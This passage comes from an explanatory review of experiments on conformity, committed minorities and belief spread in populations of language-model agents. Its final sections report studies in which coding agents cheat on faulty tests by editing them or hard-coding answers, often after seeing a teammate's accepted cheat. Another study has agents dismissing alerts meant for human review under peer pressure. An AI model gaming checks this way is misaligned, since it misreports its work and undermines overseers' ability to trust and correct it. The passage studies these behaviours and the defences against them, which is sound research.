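A developer who tests ten agents and then deploys a thousand could therefore see varied outcomes in the trial and only one in use. In the naming game, a larger group more reliably settles on the word its members' responses favour, but neither word is correct, so the outcome is no better. In the majority votes described earlier, by contrast, a larger group is more likely to be right if its members are independent and usually right.

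Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a gap between what single agents prefer and what their group chooses, which they distinguish from misalignment with human values. Their populations consist of copies of one model, and any agent can meet any other. When agents could add short justifications, groups still developed biases that grew with group size, but it is not yet known whether reversals also persist.

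### Agents that see the whole group

Agents in the naming game learn about the group one partner at a time, but those in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) see everyone's current choice. According to a summary by Starnini and colleagues, such groups tend to reach consensus even with no reward for agreeing, but large groups do so only if the model's language ability is high. The response curve suggests a reason: if a longer list of peers reduces the majority force β to 1 or less, a group with no preference stays split.

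De Marzo and colleagues, whose 2026 study supplied that curve, ran populations of 50 agents in the same way, listing peers under random names such as "pZk". They measured response curves for nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, such as "pro-EU" against "euroskeptic" and "coffee" against "tea".

In one example, groups of Gemma 3 27B agents were given the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always moved to self-identification. When only 30 per cent of agents started with self-identification, some runs ended on each side, and when only 10 per cent did, almost all runs ended on biological sex classification. Groups running on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B moved to self-identification from every starting point. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma groups ended on renewable energy from every starting point.

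De Marzo and colleagues used the fitted values of β and the bias *h* to calculate the share of option pairs on which a group could remain stuck on the option its members disfavour. It was over 60 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini, the last two being small, fast models. To check the calculation, the researchers took 20 pairs per model and ran each ten times, starting with 95 per cent of agents on the disfavoured option. The predicted boundary correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed stuck from those on which they recovered.

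Larger groups may get stuck more easily. In tests with three models and three pairs, the majority force stayed level or rose as the population grew from 20 to 500 agents, while the bias tended to shrink. This differs from the earlier finding that group size hinders consensus, possibly because newer models read long lists more reliably. Larger models within a family tended to follow the majority more strongly, though the effect was pronounced only in Qwen2.5.

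### How much of this is misalignment?

De Marzo and colleagues describe their result as "collective misalignment" among individually aligned agents. The phrase overstates what the experiment shows by suggesting that good agents form bad groups.

The percentages measure the share of pairs on which a group could stay stuck, not how often groups get stuck. A population left to itself would first have to fall below the level of support from which it can recover. In the earlier example with β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, a group recovers if more than about 40 per cent of its members hold the preferred option A. If each agent first answers alone and picks A with a probability of 60 per cent, the chance of starting below that threshold is about 5 per cent for ten agents, but only 0.14 per cent for fifty. A large group will therefore seldom get stuck by accident, although it would take very long to recover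 if it did. The risk is greater when the group inherits a majority for the other option, for example from old project notes, or when somebody deliberately creates one.

It is also unclear what the agents are supposed to be aligned with, since most of the pairs have no right answer. Six are matters of taste, and most of the others are political disputes on which the models' developers may not want them to take a side. A few pairs involve facts, such as "climate change believer" and "climate change skeptic", but the reported shares do not separate them from the rest. The researchers also inferred each model's preference from its answers to lists of peers, and did not establish that agents asked alone would give the answer that a developer or user wants.

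The set-up also removes most of what an agent could use to resist a majority. Agents had no question to work on, no evidence or reasons to read, and no memory, and they did not see their own previous opinion, so they had little to go on except the list. Soffer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning halved conformity to an unlabelled majority, but the researchers here turned it off or set it to the minimum.

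Agreement may look more durable than it is because the printed prompt template names the two opinions only in the list of peers. Once every peer holds the same opinion, the other option no longer appears in the prompt, and the agent can return to it only by producing its exact wording unprompted. This matters more for runs that have reached unanimity than for the percentages, which come from curves fitted across many different majorities.

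The study establishes that majority-following in these models is strong and regular enough to override a preference. The S-shaped curve appeared with all five prompt wordings tested, but the fitted values changed enough to move some pairs across the boundary, so any given percentage is specific to the prompt used.

### Populations that exchange reasons

El and colleagues ran more than 10,000 communities in which agents argued over questions, some of which had right answers. Most communities consisted of 32 copies of a single small model. In each of eight rounds, an agent read two-sentence messages from its neighbours, answered again and wrote a message giving its strongest reason. The questions were 40 competition mathematics problems with two options each, and 20 political statements. For mathematics, each agent's prompt contained the worked solution to a different problem, and for politics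 it described a person whose views the agent was to express.

On mathematics, communication made the majority more likely to be right, most clearly in communities running on GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3n E4B and Qwen3.5 9B. The baseline was the majority view of 32 agents before they communicated, so communication improved on a simple vote. The debates studied by Choi, Zhu and Li did not improve on a vote on average.

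The vote was unusually weak, however, because the prompt asked for a gut answer and forbade any working. The only reasons an agent saw were therefore in its neighbours' messages. Agents that had worked through the problem alone before voting might have gained as much, but the experiment didn't test this. El and colleagues also kept only questions on which a model's answers varied widely, because otherwise the agents would have had little to disagree about. Their results therefore don't show how often talk would help on an ordinary mix of problems.

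A rule fitted to find out why majorities improved gives each neighbour a weight that depends on whether it currently holds the right answer and whether the prompt describes it as one the agent tends to agree with. Among neighbours described this way, correct ones had 11 to 17 per cent more weight than wrong ones, depending on the model.

That advantage favours the right answer when neighbours are evenly split, but it almost never overcomes a three-to-one majority. For a GPT-4o mini agent with four friendly neighbours and no preference of its own, the fitted weights imply a 65 per cent chance of choosing the right answer if two neighbours are right and two are wrong. The chance falls to about 0.4 per cent if only one is right.

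The fit also does not prove that better arguments caused the difference. Messages in favour of the right answer may have contained better reasons, or the models may have leaned towards that answer whenever they reconsidered the problem. Swapping the reasons while keeping the answers fixed would help separate these explanations, but El and colleagues did not try it.

The same kind of exchange shifted opinions on politics, where there was no right answer to move towards. The researchers picked twelve statements, six where agreeing was the right-wing position and six where it was the left-wing position.

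| Model | Right-leaning at the start | Right-leaning after eight rounds | Switched left to right | Switched right to left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 75 | 96 | 23 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52 | 67 | 33 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 | 37 | 8 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53 | slightly under 53 | 13 | 15 |

*Percentage of communities (El and colleagues).*

GPT-4o mini's communities mostly began on the left and still drifted right, so a population's starting opinion does not predict which way discussion will move it. Flint and colleagues found the same for names. Twelve statements are too few to conclude that these models drift right on politics in general, but the shift shows that discussion can change a population's position without any member trying to change it.

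Even on mathematics questions, agents did not always move towards the correct answer. Among Llama agents, support for one of the two answer labels fell from 39 to 16 per cent over the rounds, although that label was correct exactly half the time. The group was amplifying a preference for the other label along with any preference for the correct solution.

A single run does not reliably show what a population will do. El and colleagues repeated each set-up four times with the same agents, question and network, and the repeats often ended differently. Their fitted rule predicted the mix of outcomes across many communities better than the outcome of a single run. It also predicted individual changes of opinion fairly well in a mixed group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the rule is not limited to small models.

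### What agents already believe

Deployed agents usually have some information of their own. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how such information changes an agent's response to its peers. They told an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim about tomorrow's temperature in Boston, then asked whether it accepted the claim. The threshold is the number of accepting peers at which the agent's probability of accepting reaches 50 per cent.

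Models needed more peers to accept a less plausible claim. For Mistral 7B, the threshold was 2.1 peers for a temperature of 22 °C, 5.2 for 35 °C and 9.9 for 45 °C. Qwen2.5 3B also accepted a plausible claim from three expert peers, but needed 9.4 peers when the prompt described them as people known for spreading rumours.

The researchers then added a prior belief to the prompt. Agents told that Boston was in a record heat wave or a cold snap needed substantially more peers before they would accept 22 °C. For Mistral, changing only the agent's belief about the forecasters' track record moved this threshold by up to 8.9 peers. Agents described in the prompt as highly sceptical accepted none of the claims, however plausible the claims were and however many peers endorsed them.

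Prior beliefs thus make an agent resist claims that contradict them, whether those claims are true or false. An agent with last week's weather report, for example, resists correction just as one with an accurate report resists being misled. This is again the trade-off between resistance and receptivity, but an instruction to be sceptical makes an agent harder to persuade of any claim, while accurate information makes it harder to persuade mainly of false ones.

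Banerjee and Moghaddas simulated groups of 30 agents, a few of which believed a claim at the start. Plausible claims spread to nearly all the agents, and very implausible ones died out. With claims of intermediate plausibility, identical set-ups sometimes ended with most agents believing the claim and sometimes with few.

Moderately plausible claims spread further when an agent's neighbours were also one another's neighbours. They reached an average of 67 per cent of Qwen agents in such a clustered network, and 43 per cent in a random network with the same number of links. The difference arises because an agent adopts a claim only when enough of its neighbours believe it. Suppose each agent has six neighbours and needs three of them to believe a claim. If the agents form a ring, each linked to the three nearest on either side, an agent next to a block of three believers is linked to all three,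 so it adopts the claim and the block grows. In a random network, the same three believers have mostly different neighbours, so few agents are linked to more than one of them. A coding team that works closely together could therefore adopt an error that would fade if the same agents had scattered contacts.

The experiment favours adoption in several ways. The standard prompt tells the agent that it tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, unless the claim is clearly false, which nearly prescribes a threshold. Peers who had not accepted the claim were described as having "not weighed in", so the agent never encountered disagreement. In the simulations of spread, agents could adopt the belief but not drop it, so correction was impossible. Both models are also small. The effect of prior beliefs is more informative than the exact thresholds, because the researchers changed those beliefs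 while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed.

### Conditions that favour correction

Following the majority does not by itself favor true answers over false ones. A population corrects its mistakes only if something else gives the right answer an advantage, which interaction then amplifies. In the mathematics communities, that advantage came from questions where thinking helps and from messages that gave reasons. Arbitrary names and political slogans offer no such advantage, so groups amplified slight differences in how the model responded to each option.

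The advantage must also be large enough to overcome any wrong majority the group starts with. A modest lean towards the truth is enough when opinion is nearly even, as the calculation with four neighbours illustrates, but not when a wrong majority is already in place. It therefore helps if agents answer before seeing one another's answers, except on misleading questions, where the first majority is usually wrong.

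From there, recovery requires evidence strong enough to outweigh the majority, such as the fifth coding agent's observation about currencies without decimal places. The agents in these populations couldn't look anything up or run checks, so the experiments may underestimate how well agents with tools would correct one another, at least on questions that a tool can settle.

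## Committed minorities and recovery from them

Every agent in those populations could change its answer. In practice, a group may also contain committed agents, which never change theirs, either because someone has tampered with their instructions or because they have evidence they trust more than the majority. Experiments measure how many committed agents it takes to make the rest of a population change their answers, and whether the rest return to their earlier answers once the committed agents leave.

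### How many it takes

Flint Ashery and colleagues started the naming game from complete agreement on one of two letters, M or Q, with every agent remembering only that letter. They then introduced agents that always chose the other letter, and looked for the smallest number of these agents that made the whole population switch. Populations that started with empty memories settled on M more often than Q.

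| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

*Results of Flint Ashery and colleagues.*

The favoured letter was harder to overturn in three of the four models. Claude populations had the weakest preference, settling on M in 26 of 40 runs, and needed the same number of committed agents to overturn either letter. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. The response curve has the same asymmetry. In the naming game, the asymmetry arises because agents that agree on the favoured letter soon have memories that make them very unlikely to try the other one, while agents that agree on the disfavoured letter are more likely to try the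 alternative.

Even within one population, the threshold therefore depends on which convention is replacing which. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured it for every pair among eight words for emotions, using four open-weight models and equations that describe large populations. In populations running on a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, committed agents could replace one word with another when they made up 3 per cent of the population, but the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. For a second pair, the figures were 21 and 29 per cent. For a third, the population abandoned one word spontaneously, and no number of committed agents could bring it back. A convention that resists direct replacement may also be replaced if the population first adopts an intermediate convention, although few such routes made the change easier.

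In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents using four models' recorded responses to eleven pairs of words. When any agent could meet any other, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn the favoured word ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-4o to 44 per cent for QwQ-32B. For the disfavoured word, it ranged from 0.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B to 26 per cent for Phi-4.

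Most populations were easier to move when each agent had only a few fixed contacts. With four contacts each, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn Phi-4's favoured word fell from 29 to 13 per cent, and the share for its disfavoured word fell from 26 to 10 per cent. One likely reason is that some agents then have a committed agent among their four contacts and meet it repeatedly. Llama was an exception, as the share needed to overturn its favoured word rose from 24 to 31 per cent. Committed agents also had more influence in well-connected positions, as the earlier network models predict.

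The measured threshold also depends on how long the experiment runs. For most models, Flint Ashery and colleagues counted only changes that happened within 30 rounds. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) studied simple programmed agents that adopt the option most common among their neighbours. The committed agents moved around the network and eventually won over everyone in most configurations, so the researchers focused on how long this took. A minority that fails in a short experiment could still succeed later, although language models may behave differently from these simple agents, especially if the committed agents stay in one place.

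The 25 per cent threshold that Centola and colleagues reported for people lies within the range for AI populations, but it does not predict the threshold for any particular AI population.

### When the committed agents are right

The same calculations apply whether the committed agents are malicious, mistaken or right. If an honest minority corrects a population's error, the correction should last after the minority leaves, unless the population's members lean towards the error. In that case, the minority may have to stay, because the population can drift back without it.

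Instructing some agents never to yield is therefore a gamble on their being right. They cannot be silenced, but they cannot be corrected either.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, reached a more sceptical conclusion about the influence of committed agents. The study measured how eight small models revised a stated probability after hearing one peer's, then used those measurements to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. When 10 per cent of the agents held permanently to a probability of 95 per cent, the population's final average moved by at most 15 percentage points. The committed agents mainly prevented agreement. The share of runs that reached consensus fell from 90.7 to 16.7 per cent for Qwen2.5 3B, and from 100 per cent to zero for Llama 3.1 8B.

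The loss of consensus may not mean that the ordinary agents disagreed. A run counted as a consensus only if the standard deviation of the agents' probabilities was below 0.12. If that calculation includes the committed agents, and they make up 10 per cent of the population, a run in which all the ordinary agents agree on one value still fails the test when the committed agents hold a value more than 40 percentage points away.

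The experiment also did not test whether honest agents can correct a popular falsehood, because the committed agents believed every claim under discussion, including the false ones. But the small shift in the average suggests that tipping is less likely when agents state probabilities and adjust them after hearing one peer at a time, with no reward for matching. Each model's tendency to revise upwards or downwards mattered much more.

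### One population that stayed and one that returned

De Marzo and colleagues tested recovery by adding committed agents to populations of 50 ordinary agents and later removing them. In one run, 35 committed agents supported "biological sex classification" over "gender self-identification". The population adopted that option and kept it after the committed agents left. In another run, 225 committed agents supported "non-renewable energy" over "renewable energy". Although they outnumbered the ordinary agents by more than four to one, the population returned to renewable energy after they left.

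The response curves predicted both outcomes, since either option was stable for the first pair but only renewable energy was for the second.

The prompt may have contributed, because it no longer included the alternative once an agent's peers all agreed. The missing option is easy to guess from a list containing only "non-renewable energy" but harder to guess from one containing only "biological sex classification".

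The researchers also changed the number of committed agents gradually, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. With Gemma 3 27B and the first pair, the population's opinion at a given number depended on the direction of the change, which is the hysteresis that the equations predict. This is weaker evidence than the withdrawal runs, because a population that was merely slow to respond would also lag behind. The population had only 50 update steps to adjust to each new number. If a step means one agent answering once, as it does elsewhere in the study, each agent answered about once on average at each number. Across the nine models, however, the observed tipping points were close to those calculated from the response curves.

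The naming game also produced both outcomes. When Flint Ashery and colleagues started populations in complete agreement on one letter, without committed agents, populations of three of the four models kept whichever letter they started with. Llama 3.1 populations kept M but quickly abandoned Q. If committed agents pushed a Llama 3.1 population to Q, it would presumably abandon Q once they left.

In some settings, longer pressure leaves a larger lasting shift. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) describes a simulated human population exposed to 80 AI agents with an opposing view. Withdrawing the agents after 10 steps left a lasting shift of 1 per cent, and withdrawing them after 30 steps left one of 5.5 per cent. Because the people were simulated, the result mainly illustrates that a population can recover only partly after the agents leave.

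### Forecasting the effect of pressure

In Magistrali and Shani's alert experiment, twelve copies of Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly met in pairs and chose whether to dismiss an alert or escalate it for human review. The prompt rewarded them for making the same choice. After 15 calm rounds, the experimenters replaced some agents with committed ones that always dismissed the alert.

The forecast of behaviour under pressure from committed agents is based on the calm rounds. It starts from how often an agent in those rounds dismissed the alert when it remembered zero to five dismissals by its partners, then accounts for how committed agents would change those memories. Suppose four of the twelve agents are committed to dismissing the alert and the other eight dismiss it 65 per cent of the time. About 77 per cent of all choices are then dismissals, so an agent remembers an average of 3.8 dismissals in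 five encounters. The forecast is the assumed rate for the uncommitted agents that matches how often agents with the resulting memories would dismiss the alert.

The ordinary agents dismissed the alert about 53 per cent of the time in calm conditions. With two, four and five committed agents, the forecast dismissal rates were 59.9, 65.4 and 68.0 per cent, and the observed rates were 60.6, 65.8 and 68.5 per cent. Every forecast was within one percentage point of the observed rate. The average error was 0.6 points, compared with 2.9 for guessing 65 per cent every time.

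The forecasts were less accurate in later tests, which used up to 48 agents, and were 2.5 to 3.3 points too high when committed agents were present. The method still did much better than testing one agent with invented memories, which overestimated even the calm rate by 18 points. Observing a calm group therefore provided information that testing a single agent did not.

The alert in these forecasts was deliberately borderline, so dismissing it was not clearly wrong. Magistrali and Shani also tried a case in which a required record was missing, so an explicit rule forbade the agents to dismiss the alert. Even when half the population was committed to dismissing it, the other agents dismissed it in only 1.1 per cent of decisions, or 4.9 per cent when the committed agents gave persuasive reasons. A clear rule protected this population much better than the agents' own judgment of ambiguous evidence.

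### Visible reasons

In most of the forecasting experiments, the ordinary agents saw one another's choices but not their reasons. Magistrali and Shani tested whether showing the reasons would weaken the committed agents' influence, using a similar borderline alert and three committed agents who argued for dismissal. Under this pressure, the ordinary agents' dismissal rate rose from 26 to 47 per cent when their reasons were hidden, but went from 43 to 41 per cent when their reasons were visible.

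When reasons were visible, dismissals no longer rose, but mostly because they were already higher beforehand. To separate the two effects, the researchers copied each population after its calm rounds and continued it both with and without six committed agents. They also replaced the ordinary agents' reasons with random words of the same length.

| Ordinary agents' reasons | Dismissals without committed agents | Dismissals with six committed agents | Increase |
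|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 55.9% | 69.9% | 14.0 |
| Visible | 62.0% | 64.8% | 2.8 |
| Random words | 37.1% | 51.0% | 14.0 |

*Average over six sets of runs, with the increase in percentage points (Magistrali and Shani).*

Real reasons, unlike random words, made agents less responsive to the committed minority. But populations that saw real reasons still dismissed more alerts under pressure than those that saw random words. In five of six populations that saw real reasons, nearly all the tracked agents dismissed the alert for three rounds in a row even without any committed agents. Evaluations of reason-sharing as a defence should therefore consider how often the population ends up dismissing alerts, as well as how much an attacker can change that. Because the alert was borderline, the experiment cannot show whether the reasons led to better decisions.

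### Recovery after removal

Magistrali and Shani next replaced six committed agents with ordinary ones after 5 or 30 rounds of pressure, with eight runs for each duration. Thirty rounds after the replacement, the average dismissal rate was 52.9 per cent following the short exposure and 53.1 per cent following the long one. The calm rates in the same runs had been 52.9 and 54.3 per cent, so the longer exposure left no lasting difference in the average.

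In each condition, only five of the eight populations ended within five points of their own calm rate. Replacing the committed agents may also have helped recovery, because the new agents had empty memories. In a smaller test with four groups, the researchers removed the committed agents without replacing them, which left six agents in each group, all of whom had experienced the pressure. The average rate returned to 53.5 per cent, but only one group ended close to its own calm rate, and all four later had another spell of frequent dismissals. Chance matters more in a group of six, so these results do not necessarily mean that the earlier pressure was still affecting the agents.

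The recovery is consistent with the fitted response curve. The curve's slope at the calm level is about 0.47, so a disturbance should shrink by about half each time the agents' memories turn over. Agents have two encounters per round on average, so a five-encounter memory turns over in less than three rounds. After that, any remaining effect of the committed agents must come from ordinary agents influencing one another.

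### Why some shifts last and others pass

De Marzo and colleagues found a second stable state for some option pairs but not others, so their results are compatible with the recovery of the alert-judging population. The alert experiment showed no sign of a second stable state, and the reason for this still needs explaining.

One likely reason is that agents judging alerts had a description of the incident, while those choosing between political labels had only a list of peers. Agents dismissed one borderline alert 21 per cent of the time when none of their last five partners had done so, and 66 per cent when all five had. In the earlier example with β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, the corresponding range is from 3 to 99 per cent. Evidence that keeps some agents dissenting from a unanimous group makes the curve shallower and a second stable state less likely.

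A partial view of the group also flattens the curve. An agent that sees everyone and always follows the majority changes its choice abruptly when the majority changes. If it follows the majority of five remembered choices, chance differences between memories make the change more gradual. The steepest slope is then about 1.9, which is still above 1, so a partial view alone would not guarantee recovery.

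Experiments also differ in whether agents can see their own earlier answers. The alert-judging agents saw their own recent choices, but De Marzo and colleagues' agents did not see their previous opinion. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), which tested agents on questions of fact, Qwen3.5 4B conformed to its peers on 8 per cent of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89 per cent when it could not. Some agents that conformed still represented their original answer internally.

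Agents that keep long histories or shared notes may recover less readily than agents that remember five encounters. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) examined single models that had been under pressure to accept a wrong answer. Telling a model to start afresh was not enough. Its answers returned to normal only when all the messages containing the pressure had left its context. Accuracy was 92.9 per cent when models were given evidence, compared with 36.8 per cent when they were given an instruction.

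The reward for matching does not explain why some shifts lasted and others did not. Magistrali and Shani instructed their agents to coordinate, which should make a shift more likely to last, while De Marzo and colleagues gave no such incentive. But shifts lasted in some populations without the incentive and faded in one that had it.

The choice of model could matter more. All of Magistrali and Shani's populations ran on Llama 3.1 8B, and populations running on the same model also returned to their preferred option in De Marzo and colleagues' example about gender and sex. Magistrali and Shani could not extend their forecasts to other model families, because those they screened nearly always gave the same answer to a given alert or were otherwise unsuitable. The randomness setting may also matter. They calculated that if choices were less random, the upper limit on their curve's slope would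 rise above 1, and they could no longer rule out a second stable state. They did not run populations at those settings.

The alert-judging population may also have had a second stable state but never come close enough to settle into it. Even with six committed agents, the others dismissed the alert only about 69 per cent of the time on average. Recovery from that level does not show what would happen if every agent started by dismissing the alert.

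A direct test would start two identical populations without committed agents, one with only dismissals in memory and the other with only escalations. If both settled at the same escalation rate, shifts in that population should be temporary. If their rates stayed different for much longer than the agents' memories last, a shift could persist. Repeating the comparison while changing one feature at a time (giving agents a full view of the group, removing the reward for matching, or using a larger model) would show which of these differences matters.

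## Experiments on how rule-breaking spreads between agents

In Magistrali and Shani's alert experiment, agents followed an explicit rule even when half the population was committed to breaking it. A rule is harder to follow when breaking it is the only way to finish a task. Several 2026 experiments put coding agents in that position and showed them a colleague who had cheated.

### A test that only a forbidden shortcut can pass

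Suppose an agent has to write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. The specification gives the usual rule, under which 1900 was not a leap year, but one of the five automatic tests wrongly treats 1900 as one, so correct code fails it. The agent can pass that test only by editing the test file or adding a special case for 1900. Either would be reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task. An honest agent leaves the test failing and reports the problem.

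Such tasks make cheating easy to measure, because code that passes the faulty test almost always contains a shortcut. Two studies from November 2026 used them: *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid) and *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty). Vaid's instructions forbade agents to change or bypass the tests or to write code for particular test inputs. An agent that could not complete the task was to write ABORT and explain why. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round in which it submitted work. About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

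### The effect of a teammate's accepted cheat

Luna agents working alone cheated in 7 per cent of cases. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 and let them open a file of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The system labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so it rejected honest work. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

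That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because chance did not decide which teams had a cheat in their file. A problem that tempts agents in one round is likely to tempt them in the next as well. Vaid removed this difficulty in later experiments by writing the file in advance:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
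| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

*Percentage of agents that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the file (Vaid).*

In this setting, one accepted cheat raised cheating by 41 to 77 percentage points, and two more raised it by at most another 10.

In one comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one that the experimenters had written. Experiments that use cheats written by experimenters may therefore understate how readily agents copy each other.

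### Permission, method or a misunderstanding

An accepted cheat might spread because agents infer from it that the system permits cheating, or because they learn a method that works. Vaid varied the text around the cheat to distinguish between these explanations.

| What the agents saw | Cheated |
|---|---|
| No code from teammates | 6% |
| No code from teammates, but a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
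| A cheat, with neither a label nor that statement | 64% |
| A cheat labelled "accepted", without the statement | 81% |
| A cheat with the statement, but no label | 88% |
| A cheat with both | 96% |
| A cheat with both, and a line reversing the acceptance after an audit | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

*Results for GPT-5.6 Luna from several of Vaid's experiments, so small differences between rows may not be meaningful.*

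Agents that read only how acceptance worked cheated far more often, so permission has an effect even when nobody has shown agents how to cheat. The team agents in Vaid's experiment had the same statement about acceptance in their instructions, which also explains why a third of them cheated in the first round, when their file was still empty.

Seeing a cheat also affects agents when there is no sign that anyone has accepted it, and 64 per cent cheated in that condition. Some of them may have been responding to what a teammate did as well as to the code. But when Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat without naming a source, cheating rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing the cheat to an accepted teammate made no further difference.

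The label "accepted" cannot separate the explanations by itself, because it means the code passed, which also confirms that the method works. The line about the audit is more informative because it withdrew the permission but left agents with the same working code. Cheating fell from 96 to 68 per cent. However, agents also read there that the cheater had been penalised, so some may have been responding to the threat of a penalty.

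Some agents may also have misunderstood the task. An agent that sees the system accept code written to fit a test may conclude that the test is right and the problem statement is badly worded. When Vaid added a note that the test was known to be faulty, copying fell from 86 to 44 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 61 to 32 per cent for Terra, but only from 95 to 81 per cent for Luna. Much of the copying by GPT-4.1 and Terra may therefore have been informational conformity about what the task required, rather than a decision to break a rule.

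Agents often mentioned the acceptance when explaining their choice. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". The earlier experiments with scripted peers showed that such explanations are weak evidence, and the changes to the label are better evidence.

### Rejections and warnings

Most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even when the file labelled it rejected, possibly because an agent that ran the rejected code would have seen it pass and so had grounds to doubt the label. Fewer agents cheated when the rejection was more credible. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the cheat also cheated, which is still about five times the rate among agents working alone. The rejected cheats remained where other agents could read them, and Vaid proposes testing whether deleting them would help.

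Warnings from honest teammates were more effective, at least when nobody had accepted the cheat. A chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule reduced the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. A message from the cheater recommending the shortcut barely changed that number (53 of 84). In another experiment with one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

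Once the file labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label. Part of the difference comes from how many agents would have cheated without a warning. Vaid estimates that a warning after acceptance cut the odds of cheating to 0.14 of their previous value, a large effect. But if 97 per cent of agents would otherwise cheat, the odds are about 32 to 1, and the warning lowers them only to 4.5 to 1, or 82 per cent. The warning also reduced the odds less after acceptance than without it, when it cut them to 0.04 of their previous value.

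A likely reason for this weakness is that a warning mostly repeats a rule already in every agent's instructions. Before the system accepts work that breaks the rule, a warning shows that at least one teammate takes the rule seriously. Afterwards, agents weigh the warning against evidence that the system accepts such work, and the system decides whether their own work counts. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before that decision.

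These experiments measure whether a correction stops agents that see cheating from copying it. They do not show whether it reforms the cheater, because Vaid had usually planted the cheater's work, so the cheater could not respond. Agents also gave up nothing to send a warning, whereas players in public goods games give up some of their own payoff to punish others.

### One cheater among 256 agents

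Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbours, unlabelled. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, that share reached only 12 per cent. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

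In naming experiments, a single committed agent is far below the share of the group needed to change the name the majority uses. But cheating can spread from a single example, because a coding agent that cheats passes a test it would otherwise fail, while an agent choosing a name gains nothing by leaving the majority.

The planted cheater did not start all of the cheating, however. It had six neighbours, at most about 3 per cent of the 191 agents that were free to choose, so most of the 11 per cent that cheated at the beginning could not have copied it directly. Another experiment suggests that some of the rest cheated because they saw honest agents fail. In teams of seven, no agents cheated when the file was empty, but 14 per cent did after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. Because the failures were unexplained, agents may have concluded that they could not pass honestly.

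Vaid found that cheating reached 34 per cent of agents in random networks and 26 per cent in clustered ones, but tested too few networks to be confident of the difference. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that moderately plausible claims, which an agent adopted only when several neighbours believed them, reached more agents in clustered networks than in random ones. A single neighbour may be enough to show an agent a shortcut, so links to distant parts of a network can help the shortcut spread.

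On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though these networks also contained a planted cheater. The evidence that cheating spreads through large networks comes from a single programming problem, and something about the problem can evidently stop it from spreading at all.

### One remark in a team chat

Ozer and colleagues gave agents a much weaker signal, in a design close to Asch's. Each of their 420 teams had three agents running on the same model and a scripted fourth member. Each agent had a different problem, whose fifth test was faulty, and instructions saying that this was the agent's fourth attempt and that the team lead had criticised the earlier ones. After all three agents had run their tests once, the fourth member either posted one message or stayed silent. In the deviant version of the message, it admitted to writing in the expected answer and added, "Everyone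 does it with these broken suites." In the honest version, it reported leaving the test failing and explaining why.

| Model | Silent peer | Honest peer | Deviant peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3 | 45.0 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3 | 73.3 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
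| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All models | 62.9 | 55.7 | 66.2 |

*Percentage of agents that cheated (Ozer and colleagues).*

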